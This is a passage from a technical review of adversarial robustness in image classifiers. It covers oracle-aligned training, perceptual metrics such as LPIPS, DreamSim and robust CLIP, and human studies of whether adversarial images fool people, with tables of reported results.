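LPIPS is a perceptual metric that compares two images by the features a neural network computes from them. The second term penalises changes that people would notice, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The usual version, based on a network called AlexNet, couldn't distinguish the two kinds of image, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. Addepalli and colleagues therefore compute LPIPS from a running average of the network they are training.

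The training loss has the same form throughout:

(cross-entropy on the original) + KL( f(x + δ) ‖ target ).

Here f gives the network's class probabilities, and KL measures how far one such set of probabilities is from another. Only the perturbation δ and the target change.

| Step | Perturbation δ | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Radius below 12/255 | ordinary attack | f(x) |
| Above that, oracle-sensitive | attack at a larger radius, cut back to the current one | α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x + δ_large) |
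| Above that, oracle-invariant | attack with the LPIPS penalty | f(x) |

The radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily to 16/255. Once it passes 12/255, the algorithm alternates between the last two steps.

The mixed target is the main idea. Suppose the network assigns an original image 90% "frog" and 10% "deer", and the version attacked at the larger radius 20% "frog" and 80% "deer". With α = 0.8, the target for the intermediate image is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% "frog" and 24% "deer", whereas in standard training it would be 90% "frog". The mixed target still trains the network to resist most of the change, but allows it to become less confident as the image starts to look like a deer.

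At equal accuracy on unaltered images, the method does better than AWP, the strongest earlier method that used no extra data. The gradient-free column combines the Square and Ray-S attacks, which Addepalli and colleagues consider a good source of strong oracle-invariant images.

| Network and method | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
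| ResNet-18, AWP | 80.5% | 49.9% | 27.2% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 29.6% | 22.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, AWP | 85.4% | 56.2% | 30.9% | 23.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 35.3% | 26.6% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the larger network gained 3 points on unaltered images, 0.8 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 2.2 under the gradient-free attacks.

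It is less clear that these gains come from alignment with the oracle, because the method also gradually increases the radius and uses a stronger version of AWP's weight changes. Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with every part of the method except the LPIPS penalty and the mixed target, which gives the following comparison.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Square, 16/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 |
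|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 80.5% | 50.1% | 28.5% | 19.7% |
| Without the two oracle parts | 77.2% | 50.5% | 32.0% | 24.9% |
| Full method | 80.2% | 51.4% | 31.2% | 22.7% |

The version without the oracle parts has the highest scores at 16/255, even against Square. The oracle parts add 3 points on unaltered images and about 1 point at 8/255. This is consistent with outdated labels harming clean accuracy, since relaxing them recovered most of the lost accuracy. But the improvement in robustness at 16/255 came from other parts of the method. The 2.2-point drop under the gradient attack could be a good sign if the network now changes its answer on images that have really changed. Checking this would require human labels for those images, which the main results don't include.

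The method is also partly circular, because it uses the network's own prediction in place of the oracle for oracle-sensitive images. If an attack fools the network but not a person, the mixed target gives some weight to the network's mistake. If the image changes but the network's prediction doesn't, the target doesn't reflect the change. The method therefore works best when the network already agrees with people fairly well.

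### A different radius for each image

A single radius can be too large for one image and too small for another. Addepalli and colleagues argue that contrast accounts for much of this variation, and a short calculation supports them. Under L-infinity, an attacker can darken an object by ε and brighten its background by ε, reducing the contrast between them by 2ε, or about 0.13 when ε is 16/255. An object that differs from its background by 0.1 can disappear completely, while one that differs by 0.5 keeps three quarters of its contrast. In their CIFAR-10 and SVHN examples, low-contrast images changed class at radii where high-contrast images did not, and their method's advantage over AWP was greatest on high-contrast test images. However, they used contrast to sort the test images, not to set the radius during training.

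The ideal radius for an image is just below its label-changing distance, ε*(x). No one knows that distance for a photograph, so existing methods use the model's predictions to set the strength of the attack. Friendly training ends an attack after the model has misclassified the image a certain number of times, and raises that number as training goes on. ATES ends the attack when the most probable wrong class leads the true class by a set margin. Both methods cap the attack at the same size for every image, but its actual size varies by image within that limit.

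In the table of training radii above, friendly training at 16/255 kept 10 points more clean accuracy than PGD training. It lost 4 points under the gradient attack at that radius and 3 points against Square (29.5% compared with 32.3%). If Square mostly preserves the content, as Addepalli and colleagues believe, then much of the robustness that friendly training gave up was useful.

We would expect this from a rule that depends on the model. When an image fools the model easily, the attack stops early even though people would see no change, so the model gets less training where it is weak. When the model is too insensitive to changes in an image, the attack continues to the outer limit and may go past ε*(x). Setting the radius according to the image's contrast would avoid this problem, because contrast doesn't depend on the model. But contrast is only a rough guide to when a person would change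 the label, which also depends on the object's shape and its resemblance to other classes.

### Does a higher robust score bring agreement with people?

The deceptive images suggest that robust networks and people rely on some of the same features, because a change that made the network label a horse as a dog made people do so too. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested how far this agreement extends.

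They took four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet at an L-infinity radius of 4/255, whose accuracies under AutoAttack were between 42% and 62%. For each pair of networks, they searched for images that one network confidently assigned to one class, such as "lion", and the other to a different class, such as "race car". They generated these images with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of numbers into an image, rather than perturbing photographs. They adjusted the numbers until the two classifiers disagreed. Using BigGAN kept the images fairly object-like. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten answers for each image.

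Each of the four networks agreed with people on about half of the images made to target it, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The majority of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time. The design forces most of the networks' apparent failure. The two networks targeted by each image give opposite answers to the same two-way question, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and their agreement rates add up to 100%. Since every pair of networks has the same number of images, the average over all four has to be 50% however people answer, and the reported figures do average exactly 50%.

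Reznik and colleagues reply that no individual network had to agree with humans only at chance. When they replaced the human answers with simulated ones derived from a single network's predictions, that network scored 85 to 88%. They are right, and this means that none of the four stood out as much more human-like than the others. But four very good networks would also have averaged 50%, because the search keeps only images on which they disagree.

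The better evidence comes from 17 other robust ImageNet models that weren't used to make or choose the images, so nothing forces their average to 50%. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, and the best model agreed 73.2% of the time. Pairs of people agreed 81.3% of the time on the same images. The 14-point gap between the models' average and the human pairs has a 95% confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in who took part or which images they saw.

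Even this comparison isn't neutral, because the images come from a search for pictures that confuse robust classifiers, and several of the 17 models share an architecture with one of the four originals. Reznik and colleagues excluded models built directly on the originals, but similar networks may still share weaknesses. The 14 points therefore don't measure how often robust models and people disagree about ordinary photographs. They do show that the best robust models are much less reliable on some images that people can classify fairly consistently.

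Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people more. Reznik and colleagues tested whether model size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy correlated with either of two measures of agreement with people. The rank correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 in either direction to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected.

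This is consistent with the models' robust accuracy, which covers only small balls around natural images. Most of the generated images presumably lie far outside those balls, where adversarial training doesn't directly constrain the models. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training moved these models towards human judgement or away from it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had earlier compared robust and ordinary models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed about an image, people tended to side with the robust one.

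## Do metrics trained on human judgements work better?

A natural response to the failures of pixel norms is to ask people which images look alike and fit a distance to their answers. The best-known result is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the metric that Addepalli and colleagues used in oracle-aligned training. To build it, Zhang, Isola and colleagues showed people a 64 by 64 pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, 2018). The distortions included blur, noise, small shifts, compression and flaws typical of images made by neural networks. The full dataset, BAPPS, has about 484,000 judgements.

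### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS relies on a network trained for some other task, usually the image classifier AlexNet. At each position in the image, each layer of the network outputs a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS compares two images x and x′ in four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and record the outputs of several layers.
2. Divide the list at each position by its length, so that every list has length 1.
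3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, and add up the squares.
4. Average the results over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x′) = Σ_l (1/(H_l W_l)) Σ_(h,w) ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_lhw − ŷ′_lhw) ‖².

Here l is the layer, H_l and W_l are its height and width, ŷ and ŷ′ are the normalised lists for the two images, w_l holds the channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

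For example, a layer might have four positions and two channels, with the outputs for two images differing at only one position, where they are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Both lists have length 5, so normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the differences are −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the differences by weights of 1 and 0.5 and then squaring them gives 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and averaging over the four positions gives a distance of 0.0125. If the second image's output had been (6, 8), it would have normalised to (0.6, 0.8), the same as the first image's, and the distance would be zero.

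Zhang and colleagues learned the weights without changing the network itself. A small extra network converted the two distances, one for each distorted patch, into a predicted probability that a person would pick the first patch. They adjusted the weights to improve these predictions and reset any negative weight to zero, because a larger difference in some feature shouldn't reduce the distance between two images. About half of the 1,152 weights learned for AlexNet ended up at zero.

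People agreed with one another on 73.9% of the choices. L2 matched their answers 63.2% of the time and structural similarity (SSIM) 63.1%. AlexNet's features matched 68.9% with every weight set to 1, and 69.8% with weights trained on human judgements (LPIPS). Guessing would match 50%, so LPIPS closes about 83% of the gap between guessing and human agreement, and L2 closes 55%. Most of LPIPS's improvement over L2 comes from the network's features, and the human judgements added less than a percentage point.

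Fitting the judgements more closely didn't help with new kinds of distortion. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet on the judgements, its score rose from 76.8% to 80.6% on the distortions used in training, but fell from 65.0% to 64.3% on the outputs of real image-processing programs. This matters because adversarial attacks also produce distortions that the training data didn't include.

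DreamSim, a later metric by Fu and colleagues, uses different networks and a different kind of human judgement. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that DreamSim joins the features of three large networks and compares the joined features of two whole images. Two of the networks are versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and the third is DINO, which learns from images alone. DreamSim is trained on human choices from NIGHTS, a dataset of high-resolution synthetic images that differ in such things as pose, perspective, colour, shape and the number of objects. It matches 90.8% of the human choices in NIGHTS before training on them and 96.2% afterwards.

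### An LPIPS limit on attacks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the pixel norm in the definition of an adversarial example with LPIPS. They start from an ideal version that uses the true perceptual distance d*, which is how different two images appear to people, and ε*, the largest distance at which people can't tell them apart. The threshold ε* may vary from image to image. The perceptual threat model allows every x′ with d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*.

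No program can compute d*, so their neural perceptual threat model uses a network's features instead. An image x′ is an adversarial example for an original x with label y if

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where φ(x) is the list of all the normalised layer outputs, scaled by layer size. This distance is the square root of the LPIPS formula with every weight set to 1. In the example above it would be √0.02 ≈ 0.14. It therefore involves no training on human judgements, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it partly to avoid having to collect any.

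Keeping an attack within this limit is harder than with a pixel norm, because a distance computed by a network has no simple projection step. Laidlaw and colleagues developed two attacks.

Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) adapts PGD. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the matrix that gives the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel, so that a small step δ moves the features by about Jδ. Among steps that move the features by a fixed amount, the one that raises the loss most points in the direction

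(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g.

Suppose an image has two pixels that affect the loss equally, but the first affects the features ten times as strongly as the second. J then has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, and the best step changes the second pixel a hundred times as much as the first. The matrix for a real image is too large to invert, so PPGD approximates the step with a few rounds of an iterative method. If the image ends up outside the limit, PPGD moves it in the direction that reduces the distance fastest until it is back inside.

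The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner did. It maximises

(largest other logit − logit of y) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. λ starts at 0.01. There are five rounds, and λ increases tenfold after each round that ends outside the limit. A final projection moves any image that is still outside the limit back within it.

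Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images generated by a faster version of LPA, giving each image the same label as its original. The faster version makes a single run and skips the final projection, so some training images exceed the distance limit. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate AlexNet.

### What people noticed

To check whether LPIPS matches perception, Laidlaw and colleagues asked online participants about 2,800 pairs of images and collected about 14,000 answers. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the two images were the same. They answered "different" for 4.1% of identical pairs. The next table gives the share of "different" answers for seven attacks, each at three limits.

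| Attack | Small limit | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 (2.4, 4.7 and 9.4) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| changes to JPEG compression values | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| small displacements of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (LPIPS 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

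The average LPIPS distance for an attack, measured with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed the attack. Even an untrained network did better than L2. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare different kinds of attack, which pixel norms do badly. But the correlation uses averages over many images, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice an attack on a single image.

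A weakness of LPIPS is that two attacks with the same distance limit can differ in how noticeable their changes are. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed LPA's changes three times as often as PPGD's. LPA is also the stronger attack, with a success rate of 98.4% compared with 68.6% for PPGD. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's images as imperceptible, but people reported a change in more than a quarter of the pairs at that limit, compared with 4.1% of pairs of identical images.

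### Attacks left out of the training

The main benefit of PAT is that it protects a classifier against attacks it hasn't trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet class, at the medium limits from the human study. In the "All five" row, an image counts as correct only if the classifier withstands each of the five attacks listed above that row.

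| Test | Trained against L-infinity | Trained against L2 | PAT, own features | PAT, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| L-infinity | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 46.8% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| JPEG | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| Displacements | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 40.8% |
| All five | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
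| LPA | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

PAT more than doubles the accuracy against all five attacks without training on any of them. The gain is largest for displacements and recolouring, which pixel norms measure badly. On CIFAR-10, PAT with the classifier's own features reached 21.9% accuracy against four attacks, about the same as a network trained each time on whichever of those four was worst (21.4%). PAT took a quarter of the time to train.

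Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by showing that attacks that are about equally visible have very different pixel norms but similar LPIPS distances. A moderate LPIPS limit covers all of these attacks, while a pixel-norm limit wide enough to include them would be too large to train with.

The CIFAR-10 result for accuracy against all four attacks also depends heavily on the missing projection, which let training attacks exceed the stated LPIPS limit. When Laidlaw and colleagues kept the training images inside the limit, this accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%, barely above the 4.0% from ordinary L2 training. Average accuracy on unseen attacks fell much less, from 45.6% to 41.4%, and was still far above the 25.3% for L2 training.

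PAT also fails to make networks robust under its own definition of adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network that did best against LPA was trained with an AlexNet distance limit of 1, but its accuracy against LPA was only 9.8% even at a limit of 0.5. Training used the faster version of the attack, which evidently didn't prepare the network for the full version.

### The metric is also a neural network

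An LPIPS limit uses one neural network to measure the size of attacks on another, and the measuring network has adversarial examples of its own. An image can be close to the original in LPIPS but look different to people, or be far from it but look the same. The noticeability study discussed earlier gave an example of the second kind of error, in which an attack on Inception V3 moved the network's features a long way before anyone saw a change.

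The first kind of error is more dangerous when the metric is used to limit an attack, because the attack searches for it. In the two-pixel example, PPGD puts nearly all of the change into the pixel that the metric is hardly sensitive to. This is right if people hardly notice that pixel either, but if they do notice it, PPGD produces a visible change with a small LPIPS distance.

The choice of metric greatly affected the measured robustness of a single PAT classifier on ImageNet-100. Its accuracy under LPA was 53.8% when distance was measured with the classifier's own features, but 2.4% when it was measured with AlexNet's. Laidlaw and colleagues used a limit of 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, because AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large, so the two limits should be roughly equivalent. The gap probably arises because an attack has to move the classifier's features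 to change its answer. If those features also define the distance, every such move uses up part of the limit. When AlexNet's features define the distance instead, the attack can look for changes that affect the classifier but not AlexNet.

A distance based on the classifier's own features can hide invariance errors, although it may seem the safer choice. If the classifier is insensitive to the stroke that turns a 3 into a 5, its features barely change and the distance between the two images is small. Training the classifier to keep the same label within that distance then teaches it to keep labelling the 5 as a 3.

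Croce and colleagues give a visual example of images that are close under a metric but don't look alike to people. They altered a plain grey image until its CLIP similarity to a chosen photograph was very high, and the result looked like noise. When they repeated this with an adversarially trained CLIP, the image showed recognisable content from the photograph.

### Attacks that optimise a perceptual score

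Jordan and colleagues were the first to measure adversarial changes with LPIPS. They combined changes to pixel values with small displacements of pixels, and attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on both. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 alone, the network's accuracy was 36.1% and the average LPIPS distance was 2.83 (multiplied by 1,000). When they also allowed displacements of up to 0.4 pixels, accuracy fell to 22.8% and the distance to 2.63. SSIM also improved. Displacements work best at edges, where neighbouring pixels differ, and changes to pixel values work best in flat areas, so an attack with both can fool the network more efficiently.

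Jordan and colleagues then ran an attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner that minimised LPIPS directly. It succeeded on every image, with an average distance of 0.231 using pixel changes alone and 0.158 with displacements. These distances are more than ten times smaller than the others, if all the figures are on the same scale. They conclude that the changes are much harder to see. That may be true, but the low LPIPS scores are weak evidence for it, because an attack that minimises LPIPS can also lower the score by exploiting the metric's errors.

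Recent attacks raise the same problem. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, combine ten existing attacks, most of them familiar pixel-norm methods such as PGD. At each stage, DASH runs all of them, takes a weighted average of the resulting images and passes it on to the next stage. It learns the weights by minimising

1.3 × (probability of the true class) + (1 − SSIM).

In DASH, lowering the true class's probability by 0.1 offsets a loss of up to 0.13 in SSIM. DASH learns only a few weights per stage, so its search is much smaller than one over all the pixels. The L-infinity attacks within it are limited to 7/255, but DASH sets no overall pixel limit, so several stages together could exceed 7/255. It also has no strict SSIM limit, because there is no exact way to project an image back to a given SSIM.

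Against one adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, DASH succeeded on 99.77% of images with an average SSIM of 0.944. Two attacks that use diffusion image generators did worse on both measures. AdvAD succeeded on 79.14% with an SSIM of 0.832, and DiffAttack on 77.24% with an SSIM of 0.912. DASH also had better LPIPS scores than AdvAD, which is more informative because DASH didn't optimise LPIPS. But Nafi and colleagues measured how visible the changes are with scores rather than human answers. Sharif and colleagues found a slightly higher SSIM, 0.95, after swapping one actor's face for another's, so we can't tell from SSIM alone whether an image's content has survived.

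### Making the metric itself robust

Croce and colleagues tested how easily an attack can change a metric's similarity choices. Each test has a reference image and two candidates, and the metric should pick the candidate that people found closer to the reference. The attacker changes the reference slightly to make the metric pick the other one.

They compared three kinds of defence:

- R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS, using the BAPPS judgements.
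- LipSim is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, trained to imitate DreamSim and then, in its more robust versions, trained on NIGHTS. Its choices come with certificates under L2.
- Croce and colleagues' own metrics use CLIP or DINO after adversarial training on ImageNet. One training method, FARE, keeps the features of an attacked image close to the original network's features for the unaltered image. Another, TeCoA, uses the names of the ImageNet classes as labels.

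LipSim can certify its choices because a perturbation of L2 length r moves the reference's features by at most r. Suppose the reference is 0.2 from one candidate and 0.8 from the other in the network's features. The perturbation can raise the first distance to at most 0.2 + r and lower the second to no less than 0.8 − r, so the choice of the closer candidate can't change while r is below 0.3. As with a classifier, the certificate shows that the choice is stable but doesn't show that people would agree with it.

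The table shows how often each metric made the same choice as people. All the CLIP rows use the same convolutional design.

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L-infinity 4/255 | NIGHTS, L2 3 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
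| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with FARE, then NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA, then NIGHTS | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

DreamSim matches human judgements best when there is no attack, but gets almost every choice wrong under attack. The adversarially trained CLIP networks lose far less accuracy. They also match human judgements better than ordinary CLIP on unaltered images, although adversarial training usually lowers accuracy and did so for these networks on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues hypothesize that the training suppresses fragile features and leaves those related to shape, which people also rely on.

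The BAPPS results are much less encouraging. Under attack, no metric in the table is right more than a third of the time, while random guessing would be right half the time. Many of these choices are close even for people, so a small perturbation is presumably enough to reverse them.

These tests cover only one kind of error, in which the reference looks the same but its features change. They define "looks the same" by a pixel norm, which perceptual metrics were supposed to replace. That is reasonable at 4/255, because a change that small is unlikely to alter which candidate people would choose. But the tests can't show whether a robust metric would assign a large distance to a large, visible change that an attacker designed to score as small.

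### Similar images and shared labels

Laidlaw and colleagues' ideal threat model allows only changes that people can't see, so it would be a safe but narrow proxy for the oracle. It excludes, for instance, a visible sticker on a road sign, which changes how the sign looks but not what it is. The difficulty starts when changes become visible, as they do in robustness tests with larger limits and often in the images LPA produces.

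Above that threshold, how similar two images are may not determine whether they share a label. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The blue circle has the same label if the task is to name shapes, and the red square does if the task is to name colours. Each task has its own oracle, so no single similarity metric can match both.

The training data for LPIPS also contain little information about what an image shows. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to reduce the influence of meaning on people's answers. NIGHTS uses whole images, but its participants judged differences such as pose and the number of objects, which often leave the label unchanged. A metric trained on these judgements may place a standing horse further from a horse lying down than from a standing donkey.

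Similarity and labels are still related. Zhang and colleagues found that among networks with a design like AlexNet's, features that classified objects better also tended to match people's similarity choices better, with a correlation of 0.64. In practice, it matters whether a better similarity metric also gives better labels.

An experiment by Croce and colleagues comes close to testing this, because it gives each image the label of its nearest labelled example, as the proof about aligned distances does. They wanted to detect pornographic images, and had 1,500 examples labelled as safe, pornographic or, for uncertain cases, intermediate.

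| Metric | NIGHTS choices | Safe images | Pornographic images | Pornographic images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 88.6% | 95.6% | 5.4% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 88.6% | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| CLIP with FARE, then NIGHTS | 95.3% | 78.4% | 85.0% | 78.8% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| CLIP with TeCoA, then NIGHTS | 95.0% | 80.2% | 80.0% | 65.6% |

The attacker could change each value by up to 8/255 and knew the metric but not the labelled examples. As with the similarity choices, DreamSim did very well without an attack but worse under attack.

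Training on NIGHTS brought the FARE network closer to people's similarity choices, from 90.6% to 95.3%, but made its labels worse for both kinds of image. For the TeCoA network, both the similarity choices and the labels improved. So a metric can match people's similarity judgements more closely while becoming a worse guide to labels. To learn when a change alters the label, a metric would need different training data, in which people say what each altered image shows.

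## How reliable is human judgement as a stand-in for the oracle?

Asking people what each altered image shows would supply labels, which similarity metrics don't provide. Those labels can be wrong if the true label is what the object actually is, since people can be fooled, as they are by camouflage and disguises. But if the true label is defined as whatever people say, people can't make mistakes, and adversarial examples for humans are impossible.

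Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, argued that a mistake can't be defined simply as a departure from human judgement. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The right answer is harder to define for object recognition, because an altered image probably no longer matches any real scene against which a label could be checked. They settled for the usual definition, which takes the label of the unaltered image as correct, and assumed that their perturbations were too small to change the correct label.

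In *Adversarial Gain*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) describe human perception as a proxy for the oracle, since image datasets record what people perceived rather than verified facts. They suggest that people may be vulnerable too, and mention "the dress", a photograph that some viewers saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The real dress was blue and black, so many viewers were wrong if the correct label depends on the dress itself, but the photograph has no single true label if it depends on what viewers see.

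A workable compromise is to define the true label as the answer most people would give under good conditions, with enough time and the option to say they can't tell. Hurried people's answers can then be judged wrong by comparison with those of unhurried people. Elsayed and colleagues in effect made this comparison, but they acknowledge that anyone who wants to fool people without a time limit will need a better source of truth than human labels.

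### Four questions to put to people

Studies of altered images ask people different questions, and the answers are not interchangeable.

| Question | What the answers measure | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What does this show? | the label | the result depends on the answer options and on how much agreement counts |
| Is this an A or a B? | which of two classes the image resembles more | nobody can answer "neither" |
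| Are these two images the same? | whether people can see the change | a visible change may leave the label intact |
| Has this image been altered? | whether the image looks suspicious | a convincing image may show a different class |

Only the first question measures the label directly, and the researcher still has to decide how many people must agree. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement for a new digit. Suppose 60% of all people would call an altered 3 a 5. The chance that at least 70% of a panel would call it a 5 is 38% with ten people, but only about 2.5% with a hundred. Whether the image counts as a 5 could depend on the size of the panel.

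Human judgements also depend on the answer options. Borji's participants could say "cannot tell", and most did so for heavily altered images. If they had been forced to choose among ten classes, each of those images would have received a label.

Studies that ask people whether two inputs are the same or different need to include identical pairs, because people sometimes report a difference where there is none. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, they did so for 4.1% of identical pairs.

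### Fooling people who have little time

Elsayed and colleagues used the two-way question to test whether attacks on neural networks also affect people. They could not inspect the inner workings of a human brain, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of an attack built for one model to work on others. They optimised each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once. A layer in front of each network blurred the outer parts of the image, roughly as the eye does.

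The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns that cut off further processing. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. There were four kinds of image:

- an unaltered photograph
- a photograph with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair
- a photograph with the same kind of perturbation turned upside down
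- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two classes

The upside-down version tests whether the perturbation just makes the picture harder to see. The perturbation is equally strong but no longer lines up with the object. Two networks that were not used to create the attacks changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of these images, while the attacks on the second and fourth kinds of image fooled them 57 to 89% of the time.

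Most participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, which gives 91 individual results. Accuracy was lower on the attacked photographs than on the unaltered ones in 69 of these results, and lower than on the photographs with the upside-down perturbation in 61. The average difference between the attacked photographs and those with the upside-down perturbation was clear for the pets and the vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

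The aeroplane test gives the cleanest result. Both available answers were wrong, so a loss of image quality could not favour either one. People still chose the attacker's class more than half the time in all three groups.

These perturbations were large enough to see. Each had an L-infinity size of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, or 40 for the aeroplane type, which is four or five times the common radius of 8. Elsayed and colleagues chose the largest size that would not change the label for someone with unlimited time. As evidence that the label stays the same, they invite readers to look at the pictures, and they cite a follow-up survey in which 13 participants viewed one spider image for longer.

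This is weak evidence that the labels were fixed, and their supplement contains an exception. Their attack made a cat that already looked somewhat like a dog look more like one, even when people viewed it for a long time. A perturbation of 8 was enough to have some effect. They hadn't used this image in the experiment, where typical images did not fool people who had time to look. But a test set may well contain such borderline photographs, and their labels are the least safe to reuse for the perturbed versions.

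Brief exposure is not much of a problem for ordinary labelling. The 346 participants in a recent online study spent an average of 6.8 seconds on each image, about a hundred times as long as Elsayed and colleagues allowed.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people more time and, in most of their eight experiments, asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen. Five of the experiments used "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as objects, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labelled a bagel. The table gives the share of people, and the share of images, for which agreement with the machine was better than chance.

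| Task | Answer options | People | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| the machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 94% |
| the machine's first choice or its second | 2 | 91% | 71% |
| the machine's label among those of all the images | 48 | 88% | 79% |
| "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 81% |
| match a label to one of several images of coloured static | 8 | 81% | 100% |
| choose another digit for a perturbed digit | 9 | 89% | 73% |

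In the first task, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fourth task matters most here because participants labelled the images themselves instead of predicting a machine's answer. Their labels matched the machine's about as often as in the first task.

The percentages are easy to misread, though. With 48 options, chance is about 2%, so an image can count as an agreement even if most people chose a different label. In the third task, the machine's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the images, far above the 10% expected by chance, but it was not among them for over a third.

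*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) describes the agreement between people and machines as weak, says it varies widely across people and images, and attributes what remains to educated guesses. For example, someone choosing between "bagel" and an unrelated label for a golden blob can pick "bagel" by colour alone. Over five experiments that controlled the choice of images and answer options, among other things, agreement fell to nearly chance. Zhou and Firestone had partly anticipated this objection by testing "bagel" against "pretzel", the machine's second choice, but agreement was also lower in that test.

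None of these tasks let people say that an image showed nothing. In Tramèr and colleagues' terms, the true label of the golden blob is presumably ⊥, and a classifier's answer to it doesn't matter. A forced choice replaces ⊥ with "bagel" and makes the network look correct. The digit experiment has the same limitation, because people had to say which digit they would pick if their first impression were not allowed. Their success shows that the perturbation carried some trace of the new class, but not that it changed the label.

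### Small changes seen without hurry

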